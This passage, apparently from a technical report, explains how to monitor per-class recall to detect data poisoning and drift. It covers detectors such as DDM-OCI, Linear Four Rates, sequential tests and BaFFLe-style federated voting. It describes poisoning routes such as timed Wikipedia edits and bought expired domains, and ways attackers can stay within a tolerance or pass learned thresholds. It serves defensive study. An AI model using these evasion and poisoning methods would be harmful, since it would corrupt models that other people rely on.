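Wang and Abraham note that EDDM does better than DDM when change is slow, and researchers have run it on poisoned streams. But its 0.90 limit stays the same whether the averages come from 40 errors or 4,000, so the rule itself does not control the false alarm rate. EDDM also needs 30 errors before it can start. For a rare class with 92% recall, it takes about 375 examples of the class to produce 30 errors. If the class makes up 0.5% of traffic, the operator would have to label about 75,000 random inputs to find them.

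### DDM-OCI and its false alarms

Wang, Minku and colleagues adapted DDM to rare classes in *Concept Drift Detection for Online Class Imbalance Learning* (2013). Their experiments showed why overall accuracy was the wrong score to watch. In one data stream, accuracy fell further when only the class frequencies changed than when the definition of the rare class changed. The rare class's recall dropped consistently only when the definition changed, provided the model had already learned to recognise the class.

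Their method, DDM-OCI (for "online class imbalance"), tracks the recall of the rare class with a weighted average that emphasises recent results:

Rₜ = ηRₜ₋₁ + (1 − η)cₜ

Here cₜ is 1 if the model recognised the latest member of the class and 0 if it missed it. With η set to 0.9, the newest result has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and so on. DDM-OCI then applies DDM's rule in reverse, raising an alarm when R minus its standard deviation falls to the best recorded recall minus three standard deviations.

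The fault is in the standard deviation, which DDM-OCI calculates with DDM's formula, √(R(1 − R)/n). That formula is correct for a plain average of n results, but R depends mostly on the last 20 or so, however many came before. For a class with 92% recall and 1,000 labels, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.86 points, when the actual figure is about 6.2. A single miss lowers R from 92% to 82.8%, a drop of far more than three of the assumed standard deviations, and a healthy class has a miss about every 12 labels.

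Wang and Abraham found that DDM-OCI assumes the wrong null distribution, the range of scores to expect when nothing has changed. When they tested it on artificial streams, they raised its alarm level from three standard deviations to 20, and it still produced between 165 and 339 false detections per 100 streams.

The original experiments had already shown DDM-OCI raising false alarms. Wang and colleagues used streams with one real change, and in one case DDM-OCI reported an average of six changes. False alarms could also delay correct detections. In another case the change came at step 500, but a false alarm at about step 434 had reset the records, and DDM-OCI did not detect the change until about step 541, compared with about step 511 for DDM. But DDM missed the change in two cases where DDM-OCI found it. The 2013 study describes DDM-OCI as "sometimes too sensitive".

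### Linear Four Rates

Wang and Abraham proposed Linear Four Rates to correct the choice of scores and the alarm levels. It monitors the recall and precision of each class in a two-class problem, using the same weighted average as DDM-OCI. Each labelled input updates two of the four rates, the recall of its true class and the precision of its predicted class.

No simple formula describes how such a weighted average varies, so the method finds its alarm levels by simulation:

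1. It estimates the long-run rate as the plain average of all N results since the last reset.
2. It generates many random sequences of N results in which each is correct with that probability.
3. It calculates the weighted average at the end of every sequence.
4. It sets the alarm levels so that only a small share of the simulated averages, such as one in 10,000, falls below the lower level, and the same share above the upper one.

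The operator can run the simulations in advance and store the levels in a table, so each check is quick. If the share is ε, a healthy rate gives a false alarm about once every 1/ε steps, or every 10,000 steps in this example. Four rates together can give false alarms up to four times as often, so Wang and Abraham suggest a Bonferroni correction. To monitor recall and precision for 20 classes, the operator would divide ε by 40.

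In 100 artificial streams where the smaller class's recall fell from 75% to 25% and accuracy stayed the same, Linear Four Rates detected the change within 200 steps in 91 of them, DDM-OCI in 43 and DDM in none. Linear Four Rates gave 10 false detections, compared with 165 for DDM-OCI and 23 for DDM. But Wang and Abraham write that they chose the settings of all the methods to show the "dominating performance" of their own method, Linear Four Rates, so these figures overstate its lead. On one collection of newsgroup messages, with several changes per stream, Linear Four Rates made 3 prompt detections across 100 streams, while DDM-OCI made 21.

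They also compared the weighted average with a plain one. The weighted average reacted sooner, but the plain average was better at detecting small changes after a long wait. An operator faces the same tradeoff when choosing any window, since using only recent labels reveals a change sooner but makes small changes harder to detect than with a long record.

Because the method also monitors precision, ordinary label shift can set off a false poisoning alarm. To avoid this, an operator can keep the simulated alarm levels for recall and use precision only to investigate an alarm.

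### When alarms reset the model

*A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (Wang, Minku and Yao, 2017) tested what happens when these detectors control retraining. The models learned from one example at a time in streams of 3,000 examples, each with a single change halfway through. After each alarm, the detector discarded the model and started a new one. The table shows results for one set of artificial streams with a sudden change. For these results, the models also trained repeatedly on examples of the rare class to compensate for its rarity. The last column gives recall for the class that was rare after the change.

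| What changed | Detector | Runs with the change detected | False alarms per run | Average delay (steps) | Rare-class recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies | None | – | – | – | 69.9% |
| | DDM-OCI | 100% | 2.2 | 45 | 4.9% |
| | Linear Four Rates | 100% | 26.2 | 63 | 6.1% |
| Inputs in the common class | None | – | – | – | 69.6% |
| | DDM-OCI | 100% | 1.3 | 594 | 3.6% |
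| | Linear Four Rates | 100% | 4.0 | 528 | 6.1% |
| Definitions of the classes | None | – | – | – | 3.3% |
| | DDM-OCI | 97% | 1.0 | 1,166 | 0.4% |
| | Linear Four Rates | 91% | 3.9 | 783 | 1.3% |

Both detectors found nearly every change, but the models did far better without them in the first two cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to repeated resets, which erased what the model had learned about a class with few examples. Even a reset after a correct alarm could do harm when only the frequencies or the common class had changed, because much of what the model had learned was still valid.

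When the models did not train repeatedly on rare-class examples, neither detector detected the change in the common class's inputs. By then the models recognised none of the rare class, so recall for that class could not fall further. Resetting was not always harmful, since another detector that gave fewer alarms improved the model's performance on Twitter posts, whose topics change quickly.

The damage in this study came from the response to the alarms. An operator who investigates each alarm and leaves the model in place loses only the time spent on false ones. Automatic retraining is especially risky if poisoning caused the drop, because DDM, DDM-OCI and Linear Four Rates all train the new model on the examples that arrived between the warning and the alarm, which may include poisoned ones.

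*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (Yu, Abraham and colleagues, 2017) reduced false alarms by adding a second test. When Linear Four Rates raises an alarm, the method trains a new classifier on labelled data from before the suspected change and measures its error on data from after it. It then pools the two sets, splits them at random, and trains and measures again, repeating this 1,000 times in the experiments. It confirms the alarm only if the original error is higher than nearly all the errors from the random splits.

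If the two tests err independently, the chance of a false alarm is the product of their separate chances, so a second test with a 5% false alarm rate removes 95% of false alarms. But if each test misses 10% of real changes, together they miss 19%. In experiments on four data streams, the second test removed many false alarms, and it noticeably increased missed changes on only one.

This second test is unsuitable for confirming an alarm about a poisoned update because it trains new classifiers on the labelled stream and never evaluates the deployed model. If an update damaged the model while the traffic and its correct labels stayed the same, the original split would look like the shuffled ones, and the method would classify a correct alarm as false.

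### A test that stays valid at every look

Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a test that an operator can check after every label without increasing the permitted chance of a false alarm. It compares two error rates: R_S, the model's error rate on the baseline data, and R_T, its error rate on live traffic. The operator also chooses a tolerance, ε, which is the largest increase that is acceptable. The test decides between two hypotheses:

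H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε

H₁: R_T > R_S + ε

The operator knows neither error rate exactly. The test therefore calculates an upper bound, U, on the baseline error from a fixed set of labelled examples. After each new live label, it updates a lower bound, L, on the live error, and it raises an alarm when

L > U + ε

If H₀ is true, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ, however long it runs. The operator splits δ between the two bounds, usually equally. To apply the test to one class, the operator uses only labelled members of that class and counts each miss as an error, so an error rate of 8% means a recall of 92%.

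For repeated checks to be safe, L has to be correct at all times at once. One way to build such a bound uses an imaginary gambler. To test whether the miss rate could be as low as m, the gambler starts with $1 and bets on misses at odds that would be fair if the miss rate were exactly m. If the true rate is m or lower, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If the gambler reaches $40, the test rules out m. L is the highest miss rate ruled out.

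An operator could instead use ordinary tests and divide δ among all future checks, for instance by giving check i a share of 6δ/(π²i²). These shares add up to δ, but if δ is 5%, the 52nd check gets only about 0.001%. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, dividing δ this way gave looser bounds than betting because it doesn't account for how closely each check resembles the one before.

The guarantee requires no assumption about the kind of distribution shift, and labels can arrive late or in batches. The error rate can also change while the monitor runs, but the test then uses a different form of L and compares the baseline with the average live error since monitoring began. Other versions raise an alarm at a fixed score, such as 80% accuracy, or after a proportional increase in error.

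The experiments tested distribution shift and included neither poisoning nor per-class scores. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas changed the proportions of two overlapping classes, which produced both harmful and harmless shifts. They ran 250 trials for each of 20 class proportions, with 2,000 live labels per trial. The tolerance was 5 points, and the baseline came from 1,000 labels, which put U about 2.5 points above the measured error. Bounds that accounted for the variance of the errors detected more of the harmful shifts, with fewer labels, than a standard bound that ignored it. In another simulation, the proportions changed in steps every 200 labels, and the test consistently detected the harmful increase.

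Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a network trained on clean handwritten digits on several kinds of distorted digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Across 50 runs for each distortion, only moving the digit within the picture was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. In a third experiment, they added fog to CIFAR-10 pictures and tested a model that gives a set of possible labels for each picture. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest fog consistently made the sets miss the correct label too often. A detector that reacted to every change in the inputs would also have raised alarms for the harmless distortions.

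Later researchers, including Zhang and colleagues in 2026, extended the test to settings with few or no labels.

### Twenty classes and the cost in delay

With the Bonferroni correction and a combined 5% limit across 20 classes, each class has a δ of 0.25%, which the operator divides equally between the two bounds. The imaginary gambler then has to reach $800 instead of $40. The baseline bound also loosens. If the model missed 80 of 1,000 baseline examples, U rises from about 9.9% with one class to about 11.0% with 20.

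A simple formula gives the smallest average number of labels that such a test needs:

ln(1/δ_T) / (p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)))

Here δ_T is the share of δ used for the live bound, p is the true miss rate after the drop, and m is U plus the tolerance. The figures in the table are for a drop that is already present when the test starts. Practical versions of the test need more labels, because nobody knows the best bets in advance.

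| Tolerance | Recall falls from 92% to | Labels needed, one class monitored | Labels needed, 20 classes monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 82% | 120 | 310 |
| 0 points | 62% | 13 | 27 |
| 5 points | 82% | 1,000 | 4,600 |
| 5 points | 62% | 23 | 48 |

For the large drop, monitoring 20 classes roughly doubles the delay, which is still less than a week at 100 labels per class per week. For the smaller drop with a 5-point tolerance, the delay increases from 10 weeks to 46. The miss rate has risen to 18%, and the test has to show that it is above 16%, only 2 points lower. Using 10,000 baseline labels instead of 1,000 reduces U to about 8.9% and shortens the delay from 4,600 labels to about 1,000.

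A long healthy period before the attack can also delay the alarm, because the test averages all live labels since it started. Suppose the monitor has run for a year and collected 5,200 labels for a class at 92% recall, and then an update lowers recall to 62%. With 20 classes and a 5-point tolerance, the alarm requires an average miss rate of at least 16%, which takes another 1,900 labels, or 19 weeks, to reach. The operator can avoid this by restarting the test after every update. But each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm, so the operator also has to divide δ among the updates.

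Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another solution, which is to start a new test at every label and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but it guarantees an average of at least 1/δ labels between false alarms. At a δ of 5%, the guarantee is only 20 labels, though the real average is usually much longer. The CUSUM works this way. With a limit of 41, its guaranteed average by the same reasoning is about 120 labels, while the calculated average is 3,700.

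A CUSUM suits an operator who has a good baseline and can accept a false alarm about once a year. With a limit of 69, it needs about 143 labels to detect a 10-point drop, less than half of the 310 in the table for a tolerance of zero. The sequential test is better for an operator who has to justify an alarm to others, because it allows for uncertainty in the baseline and gives a firm limit on false alarms.

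### The tolerance is a human choice

The guarantee holds for any tolerance, so the operator has to choose one by deciding how many extra misses the people who rely on the class can accept. Podkopaev and Ramdas use 5 points in some experiments and 10 in others as examples of a significant drop. For a malware detector, a 5-point tolerance means accepting 50 more misses per 1,000 files in a family.

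A tolerance also means that an attack can do limited damage without being detected. If poisoning lowers a class's recall by 4 points and the tolerance is 5, H₀ is true, so the guarantee that limits false alarms also means the attack will probably never cause an alarm, no matter how many labels the operator buys. In the earlier example, total failure in a group that makes up 5% of a class lowers recall by 4.6 points, which would fall within this tolerance.

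Setting the tolerance to zero removes that protection for the attacker, but then any lasting decline can trigger an alarm, including harmless variation from retraining. If a class's recall normally varies by 2 points between training runs, a long-running test with no tolerance will eventually raise a statistically correct alarm over an ordinary 2-point loss. The operator can set each class's tolerance just above its normal variation and run separate tests on the groups where even a few extra misses would do serious harm.

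## Comparing each model update with earlier ones

An operator who has accepted many versions of a model can measure how much each class's score normally changes between versions, and judge the next version against that. Researchers developed this approach mainly for federated learning, in which a shared model changes thousands of times and some of the people training it may be attackers.

### Federated learning

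In federated learning, many participants, such as phones, cars or hospitals, train one model together without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a random selection of participants. Each one trains it a little further on its own examples and sends back the changes, called an update. The server then averages the updates into a new shared model.

Any participant may be malicious, and one is enough to plant a backdoor in a single round. The server cannot search the training data for poison because it never receives it. Often it cannot inspect individual updates either. These could reveal private information, so a protocol called secure aggregation gives the server only their combined result. But the server can have each new shared model tested before accepting it, and keep the previous model if the new one fails.

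### How BaFFLe describes an update

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, proposed a test based on per-class errors. In each round, the server picks some participants as validators and sends them the new model and the last few accepted ones. Each validator then follows these steps on its own labelled examples:

1. For every class, it measures the share of its examples that belong to the class and that the model mislabels.
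2. For every class, it also measures the share of its examples that the model wrongly assigns to the class.
3. It subtracts the new model's figures from those of the previous model.
4. It treats the resulting list of changes as a point and calculates how far that point lies from the points of earlier updates.
5. It votes to reject the new model if the result is above a threshold.

The first measurement rises when a class loses recall, and the second rises when inputs from other classes spill into it. The earlier example of flipped labels had three classes with 1,000 test examples each, and the attack made the model label 300 more members of A as B. A validator with those 3,000 examples would record the following:

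| Class | Members mislabelled, before and after | Change | Inputs wrongly assigned to it, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7%, 12.7% | −10 points | 2.7%, 2.7% | 0 |
| B | 2.7%, 2.7% | 0 | 2.7%, 12.7% | −10 points |
| C | 2.7%, 2.7% | 0 | 2.7%, 2.7% | 0 |

A negative change means the model got worse. The point for this update is (−10, 0, 0, 0, −10, 0), while a typical clean update would give a point near zero. With ten classes, each point has 20 numbers.

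### The local outlier factor

BaFFLe uses the local outlier factor, an existing method for finding outliers, to decide whether a point is unusual. This method compares the distance from a point to its nearest neighbours with the distances between those neighbours and their own neighbours. A factor of about 1 means that the point is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs, while a factor well above 1 means that it is isolated.

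The table gives an example with a single number, the change in one class's error, and two nearest neighbours.

| Changes in the last three accepted updates | Change in the new update | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1, 0 and +0.1 points | +0.2 points | 1.2 |
| −0.1, 0 and +0.1 points | +0.5 points | 2.6 |
| −1, 0 and +1 points | +0.5 points | 0.9 |

In the second row, the new value is on average 0.45 points from its two nearest neighbours, which are only 0.1 or 0.2 points from the others. In the third row, the same 0.5-point change is not unusual because recent updates varied much more.

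With a history of 20 updates, BaFFLe compares each new point with its ten nearest neighbours. The threshold is the mean factor of the last five accepted updates, and a validator votes to reject a new update if its factor is higher. Unlike the fixed thresholds described earlier, this rule doesn't require anyone to choose a permitted drop in advance. However, it also sets no limit on acceptable damage, because it only tests whether a change is unusual.

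The mean is a strict threshold. If clean updates had factors spread evenly around their mean, a validator would vote against about half of them. The rule also doesn't account for the direction of a change, so an update that greatly improves one class can look as suspicious as one that damages it.

The factor is also less sensitive when there are many classes, because it depends on the distance across all the numbers at once. Suppose each number normally varies by 0.1 points and an attack shifts two of them by 1 point. With ten classes, the poisoned point is typically about 2.5 times as far from a clean point as two clean points are from each other. With 1,000 classes, it is only about 2% farther, because small random changes in the other 1,998 numbers make up nearly all of the distance. This hides the damage much as overall accuracy does, so a monitor with many classes also needs a separate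 check for each class.

### Voting on the new model

The server rejects the new model if the votes against it reach the quorum, such as five out of ten. Voting can make the decision much more reliable than the individual checks. Suppose each validator wrongly rejects 15% of clean models and correctly rejects 80% of poisoned ones, and that they make mistakes independently. With ten validators and a quorum of five, the group rejects 1% of clean models and 99% of poisoned ones. Real validators judge the same model, so their mistakes are partly linked and the gain is smaller.

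Malicious validators can lower the detection rate or raise the false alarm rate. If three of the ten always vote to accept a poisoned model, five of the seven honest validators have to reject it, which lowers the group's detection rate to 85%. If the three always vote against clean models, two mistaken votes from honest validators are enough to reject one, and the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 28%.

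Andreina and colleagues estimate that the vote can tolerate three malicious validators out of ten, even if half of the honest ones misjudge the model. Their estimate assumes only that correct honest votes must outnumber malicious ones. Half of the seven honest validators is 3.5, which is more than the three malicious votes but less than a quorum of five, so the real limit also depends on the quorum.

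### Results and sensitivity to settings

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 images with 100 participants and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 3,550. The server chose ten validators in each round. The researchers started with a model that was over 90% accurate, ran 50 more rounds and injected three poisoned updates, in rounds 30, 35 and 40. On CIFAR-10, the attack made the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. On FEMNIST, it made the model label one whole class as another.

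The table shows the results with a quorum of five. Each range covers three ways of dividing the data between the participants and the server.

| History | Who checks | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | Attacks missed, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, FEMNIST | Attacks missed, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 updates | Participants | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| | Server | 16.4–19.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
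| | Both | 2.1–3.6% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 updates | Participants | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Server | 11.4–19.3% | 0% | 0–17.9% | 0% |
| | Both | 2.9–4.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 updates | Participants | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |
| | Server | 2.1–16.8% | 0–40% | 1–22% | 0% |
| | Both | 0–3.2% | 0–20% | 0% | 0–10% |

With a 20-update history, voting reduced the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 11–19% to about 4% or less and missed no attacks. The researchers found that any quorum from five to seven worked well on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST the quorum made no difference because all the validators detected the attack.

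The length of the history mattered far more. With a history of ten updates, the method missed every attack on FEMNIST, and with 30 it missed up to 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when only participants voted. Andreina and colleagues suggest that ten updates were too few for comparison, and that a longer history may contain many small outliers, which make a new outlier look less unusual. They chose 20 after seeing these results, so the figures for 20 are probably somewhat optimistic. An operator with different data would have to find the right length by testing against simulated attacks.

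The FEMNIST failure is a good reason to keep a fixed limit alongside a learned one. The attack targeted an entire class, so if it had succeeded on even half of the class's members, recall would have fallen far beyond a 10-point limit. Yet the model passed the learned threshold every time. An accepted attack also becomes part of the history and can make the next attack look normal.

Andreina and colleagues repeated each experiment only five times, so each miss rate comes from at most 15 attacks. A detector that misses none of 15 attacks could still have a true miss rate of up to about 18%.

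Per-class errors revealed the CIFAR-10 backdoor even though none of the validators had pictures of cars with striped backgrounds. This was possible because planting the backdoor in one round also changed the model's errors on ordinary pictures, usually in one or a few classes. This method would miss an attack without that side effect, so the results do not contradict the earlier finding that backdoors can leave ordinary test scores unchanged.

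Andreina and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked. On CIFAR-10, with a 20-update history, the participants and the server together missed none of these attacks. Participants alone missed 11% in one of the three data splits and none in the others. The server alone missed 33% in two of the three splits. Knowing the rule helped the attackers less when many participants checked the updates, because the attackers could not see the participants' private examples.

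In another experiment, training began from scratch and the attacker poisoned rounds 100 and 300, before the defence was active. On CIFAR-10, these backdoors faded within about a round because the model was still changing quickly. Once active, the defence caught all but one of the later attacks across the two datasets. Starting it earlier would have caused more false alarms, since clean updates also change the errors a lot early in training.

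The method also requires sending a lot of data to every validator. Each model is about 10 megabytes, so a 20-update history is about 200 megabytes. The researchers expect compression to reduce this to about 20 megabytes.

### Comparing participants with one another

If the server can see individual updates, it can compare the participants' models within a round instead of successive shared models. *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Englund and colleagues, 2022) tests a detector that does this. The server measures each participant's model on the same test pictures and flags any whose accuracy is too far below the group's average. The permitted gap shrinks during training, from about 12 points to about 5, because the models become more alike.

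A second version also compares accuracy on each label, which is recall for that class. It permits a gap 4.8 times as wide for a single label, or about 24 percentage points by the last round. The researchers chose this factor because it rarely gave false alarms.

They tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with ten participants, two of them poisoned, over 16 rounds. Each experiment therefore had 32 poisoned updates and 128 clean ones.

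| Poisoning | Version | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels on 36% of pictures | Overall accuracy | 16 | 16 | 3 |
| All of one label changed to another | Overall accuracy | 14 | 18 | 1 |
| All of one label changed at random | Overall accuracy | 6 | 26 | 3 |
| All of one label changed at random | Overall and per-label accuracy | 22 | 10 | 3 |

Checking each label greatly improved detection when the poison affected only one class. Finding half of a participant's poisoned updates may be enough, because the same participant returns every round. Valadi and colleagues tried excluding participants after three alarms in ten rounds, but they tested this only on two participants who sent the model back without training it, rather than on poisoners. The server excluded both in the third round. The final model was no more accurate than without the exclusions, probably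 because it had less data to learn from.

Without this detector, an operator would have seen the accuracies of the final shared models. The table lists the five classes whose accuracy changed most.

| | Clean baseline | One label changed to another | Bird labels changed at random | Two participants did no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 57.4% | 68.4% | 46.1% | 61.5% |
| Cats | 65.2% | 56.6% | 58.0% | 61.9% |
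| Deer | 83.4% | 72.7% | 84.9% | 83.8% |
| Dogs | 69.0% | 73.9% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Horses | 86.0% | 84.3% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| All ten classes | 80.4% | 80.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |

When the poisoned participants changed one label to another, overall accuracy stayed almost the same but fell by 11 points for deer and 9 for cats. But per-class accuracy also changed when no labels were wrong. In the run with exclusions, it was 7 points below the baseline for horses and 7 above for birds. A 9-point drop in one class is therefore weaker evidence of poisoning than it looks, at least for a model this unstable.

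Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted gap depends only on the round number, so it would need adjusting for any other model or dataset. They also acknowledge that they gave all the participants similar data. In practice, a participant that has few examples of deer would score badly on deer without any attack, so the researchers recommend excluding any label that some participants lack.

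### Later methods

Most recent defences for federated learning keep some part of this approach but no longer use per-class errors.

| Method | What it compares | Uses per-class errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Andreina and colleagues, 2020 | Each shared model with recent accepted ones | Yes |
| Valadi and colleagues, 2022 | Participants' models with their average | Yes, in the second version |
| Representational dissimilarity, 2025 | Participants' output patterns with one another | No |
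| KeTS, 2025 | Each participant's update with its previous one | No |
| FedTrident, 2026 | Participants' output-layer changes with one another | Only in an optional check |
| ARGUS, 2026 | Suspected backdoor triggers found by different participants | No |

In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) object that a careful attacker can make a poisoned model score as well as a clean one on validation data, and that BaFFLe discards a whole round's work when it rejects a model. Their method keeps the local outlier factor but applies it to participants. The server gives every participant's model the same sample of inputs from each class and records how similar its outputs are for each pair of inputs. It then removes participants whose patterns are outliers and repeats the calculation until it finds no more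 outliers. The method identified malicious participants with an average F1 score of 97.6%. Outputs can change before any predicted label does, so they contain more information than a count of errors, but the server needs access to each participant's model.

*KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) compares each participant only with its own past. It measures how much the direction and size of an update differ from the participant's previous one, and lowers the participant's trust score when the difference is large. A participant with unusual data can therefore differ from the others without losing trust, as long as its updates are consistent. The method does not measure per-class performance, and its main tests used attacks meant to lower overall accuracy.

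*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) comes closest to a per-class monitor. It protects models that cars use to recognise road conditions, such as dry, wet or icy surfaces. The attackers relabel dangerous roads as safe. In one experiment without a defence, the attack lowered recall for severely uneven roads from 68% to 47%, while overall accuracy fell only from 75% to 69%.

FedTrident's main filter looks for unusual changes in the parts of the model that produce the two affected labels. An optional check then tests the combined model and discards it if, since the previous round, recall for the attacked class has fallen by more than 10 points or the share of that class's examples assigned to the attacker's chosen class has risen by more than 10 points. These limits are fixed rather than based on the update history. Because the check compares each model only with the previous round's,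 it can miss gradual damage, as a moving baseline can.

The published procedure is also flawed because it saves the new recall as the baseline for the next round even when it has just rejected the model. A second poisoned model with the same low recall would then show no drop. Storing the score of the last accepted model instead would avoid this. Liu and Papadimitratos report that their filter works without the optional check, so their good overall results are not evidence for the check.

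*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a defence for networks without a central server. Each participant checks the models it receives for signs of a backdoor trigger. Uneven data cause many false alarms in this check. For example, a participant with mostly deer pictures sends updates that push the model towards the answer "deer", which can resemble an attack. Participants then ask others to confirm what they find. Biswas and colleagues found that false triggers look different to each checker, while a real one looks similar to all of them, so ARGUS rejects an update only if enough checkers find similar triggers. In the experiments, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from over 70% to below 7%.

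A per-class monitor could use the same idea. BaFFLe counts votes without recording which class prompted each one. If validators also reported which class had lost members and which had gained them, the server could require agreement on the pair. Ten classes give 90 such pairs, so validators making random errors would rarely name the same one, while a label-flipping attack should lead most of them to name the same pair. None of these studies tested this version.

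### Retraining a single company model

A company that retrains its own model can copy much of BaFFLe's procedure. It can keep every accepted version, run each new one on the same trusted set, and record two counts for each class: how many examples of the class the model missed, and how many other examples it wrongly assigned to the class. Over time, these records show how much each class's errors normally vary between versions. The company can also keep using the old version until the new one passes.

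The conditions that made BaFFLe work are harder to reproduce. A history of 20 updates takes a few minutes or hours to build when rounds are short, but 20 months when a company retrains monthly. Suppose the company raises an alarm when a class's recall is more than three standard deviations below the mean of earlier versions, and that recall is normally distributed and independent between versions. The table shows how the length of the history affects false alarms.

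| Earlier versions | False alarms per class and update | Chance of any false alarm among 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6% | 41% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 8% |
| Very many | 0.13% | 3% |

Five versions are too few to estimate normal variation well enough to set a reliable limit. The company could lengthen the history by retraining on old copies of its data, such as those from the end of each past month. Repeated training runs on one copy are less useful because they show how much results vary by chance in training, but not how much they vary with ordinary new data.

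The history also has to be clean, and this matters more for a company than in BaFFLe's experiments. A malicious federated update happens once, and later honest updates can overwrite its effects, whereas poisoned examples in a company's dataset influence every later version until someone removes them. Like the baselines described earlier, limits learned from such a history hide poison that was present from the start and can adapt to slow damage.

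BaFFLe also relies on each update changing the model only slightly. In each federated round, a few participants adjust an existing model, so a sudden change in one class stands out. When a company trains each version from scratch, the versions are more independent of each other. If a class's recall has a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs, a limit of three standard deviations allows a 6-point drop. Continuing from the previous version would make the changes smaller, but would carry over any damage already in the model. Combining several months of new data in one update makes the changes larger and makes it harder to find the batch responsible for a drop.

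Diverse validators are the hardest condition to copy. Splitting one test set into ten parts and holding a vote adds little, because all the parts come from the same collection and miss the same kinds of input. Testing on the whole set at once would be better because it reduces chance error. Independent validators need examples from different sources. Regional offices, customers or outside contractors could each collect and label a private set and report only which classes got worse. An attacker who learned what was in one set would still have to avoid causing errors in the others.

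A company that buys data from several suppliers could also adapt the comparison between participants. It could train a small model on each supplier's data, test each model on the trusted set, and look for one that does unusually badly on one class. This would narrow the search for poisoned examples, which a comparison of complete models cannot do. But suppliers with clean data can differ widely in which classes they cover, so a low score may only mean that a supplier had few examples of that class.

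## Do sudden drops mean poisoning and gradual drops mean distribution shift?

Once an operator has confirmed that a class's recall has fallen, the speed of the fall is the easiest clue to obtain about the cause, because the monitor has already recorded it. The best-known rule for interpreting it comes from *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the guidance, distribution shift is more likely if performance changes slowly, and an attacker is more likely if the changes are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions".

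The agencies reason that drift usually begins with small losses that grow if nobody corrects them, while attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and by a large amount. The agencies cite no study for the rule and don't estimate how much a sudden drop raises the probability of poisoning, or a gradual drop that of drift.

Two attacks described elsewhere in the guidance fit the rule well. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a snapshot, and anyone who trains on that snapshot receives all the edits at once. An analysis cited by the NSA found that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Other datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy those domains and replace their contents, and for some datasets, spending $60 on domains is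 enough for an effective attack. In both cases the poison enters the model in a single round of training, and any damage appears with the next update.

### When speed is informative

The rule works only if the monitor can distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual one, which is often hard when the score is noisy. Suppose a class's recall falls by 5 points, either at once or in equal steps over four weeks, and experts label 100 members of the class each week. Even an operator who knew the size of the drop and the week it began, and used the best possible test on those four weeks of data, would mistake one kind of drop for the other about 23% of the time. With 20 labels a week, the error rate would be 37%, compared with 50% for guessing.

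Averaging makes the score less noisy but can also make a sudden drop look gradual. If the operator plots mean recall over the last four weeks, a sudden 20-point drop looks like a decline of 5 points a week.

Infrequent retraining can make gradual poisoning look sudden. Suppose a class loses 0.4 points of recall for every week of slightly poisoned data, but the company retrains only once a quarter. Recall stays level for 13 weeks and then falls by 5.2 points in one update. Gradual, non-malicious changes in the training data would produce the same sudden drop. The speed of a drop is therefore most informative when the model learns almost continuously or the operator can see how the training data changed between updates.

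### Sudden drops without an attacker

The guidance itself lists several causes of drift that can take effect suddenly. One is a change of units, such as a data field switching from miles to kilometres. Suppose a bank's model flags any payment made more than 100 miles from the customer's home. After the switch, the model treats 100 kilometres as 100 miles, so it also flags every legitimate payment made between 62 and 100 miles away. Recall for legitimate payments falls the same day, and so does precision for fraud. Flipped labels produce the same pattern, in which the model assigns members of one class to another.

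The NSA and its partners also mention a new type of malware that was not in an antivirus model's training data, and a merger that changes which files employees open, so that a security system flags ordinary work as a threat. Either change can lower recall for a single class within days.

Retraining on clean data can also cause a sudden drop. In the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, clean training nearly halved one score in a single update, so anyone judging by the speed of the drop would have wrongly suspected an attack.

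COVID-19 caused a real example of a rapid change in a model's inputs. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. From March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage appeared much more often, while fewer patients came in with other illnesses. Radiologists could easily see both changes.

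The researchers tracked a classifier that looks for 14 conditions. Their main score was the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it, averaged over the conditions. They also ran a test that needs no labels:

1. They drew 500 X-rays from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between them. When too few patients came in, they lengthened the periods.
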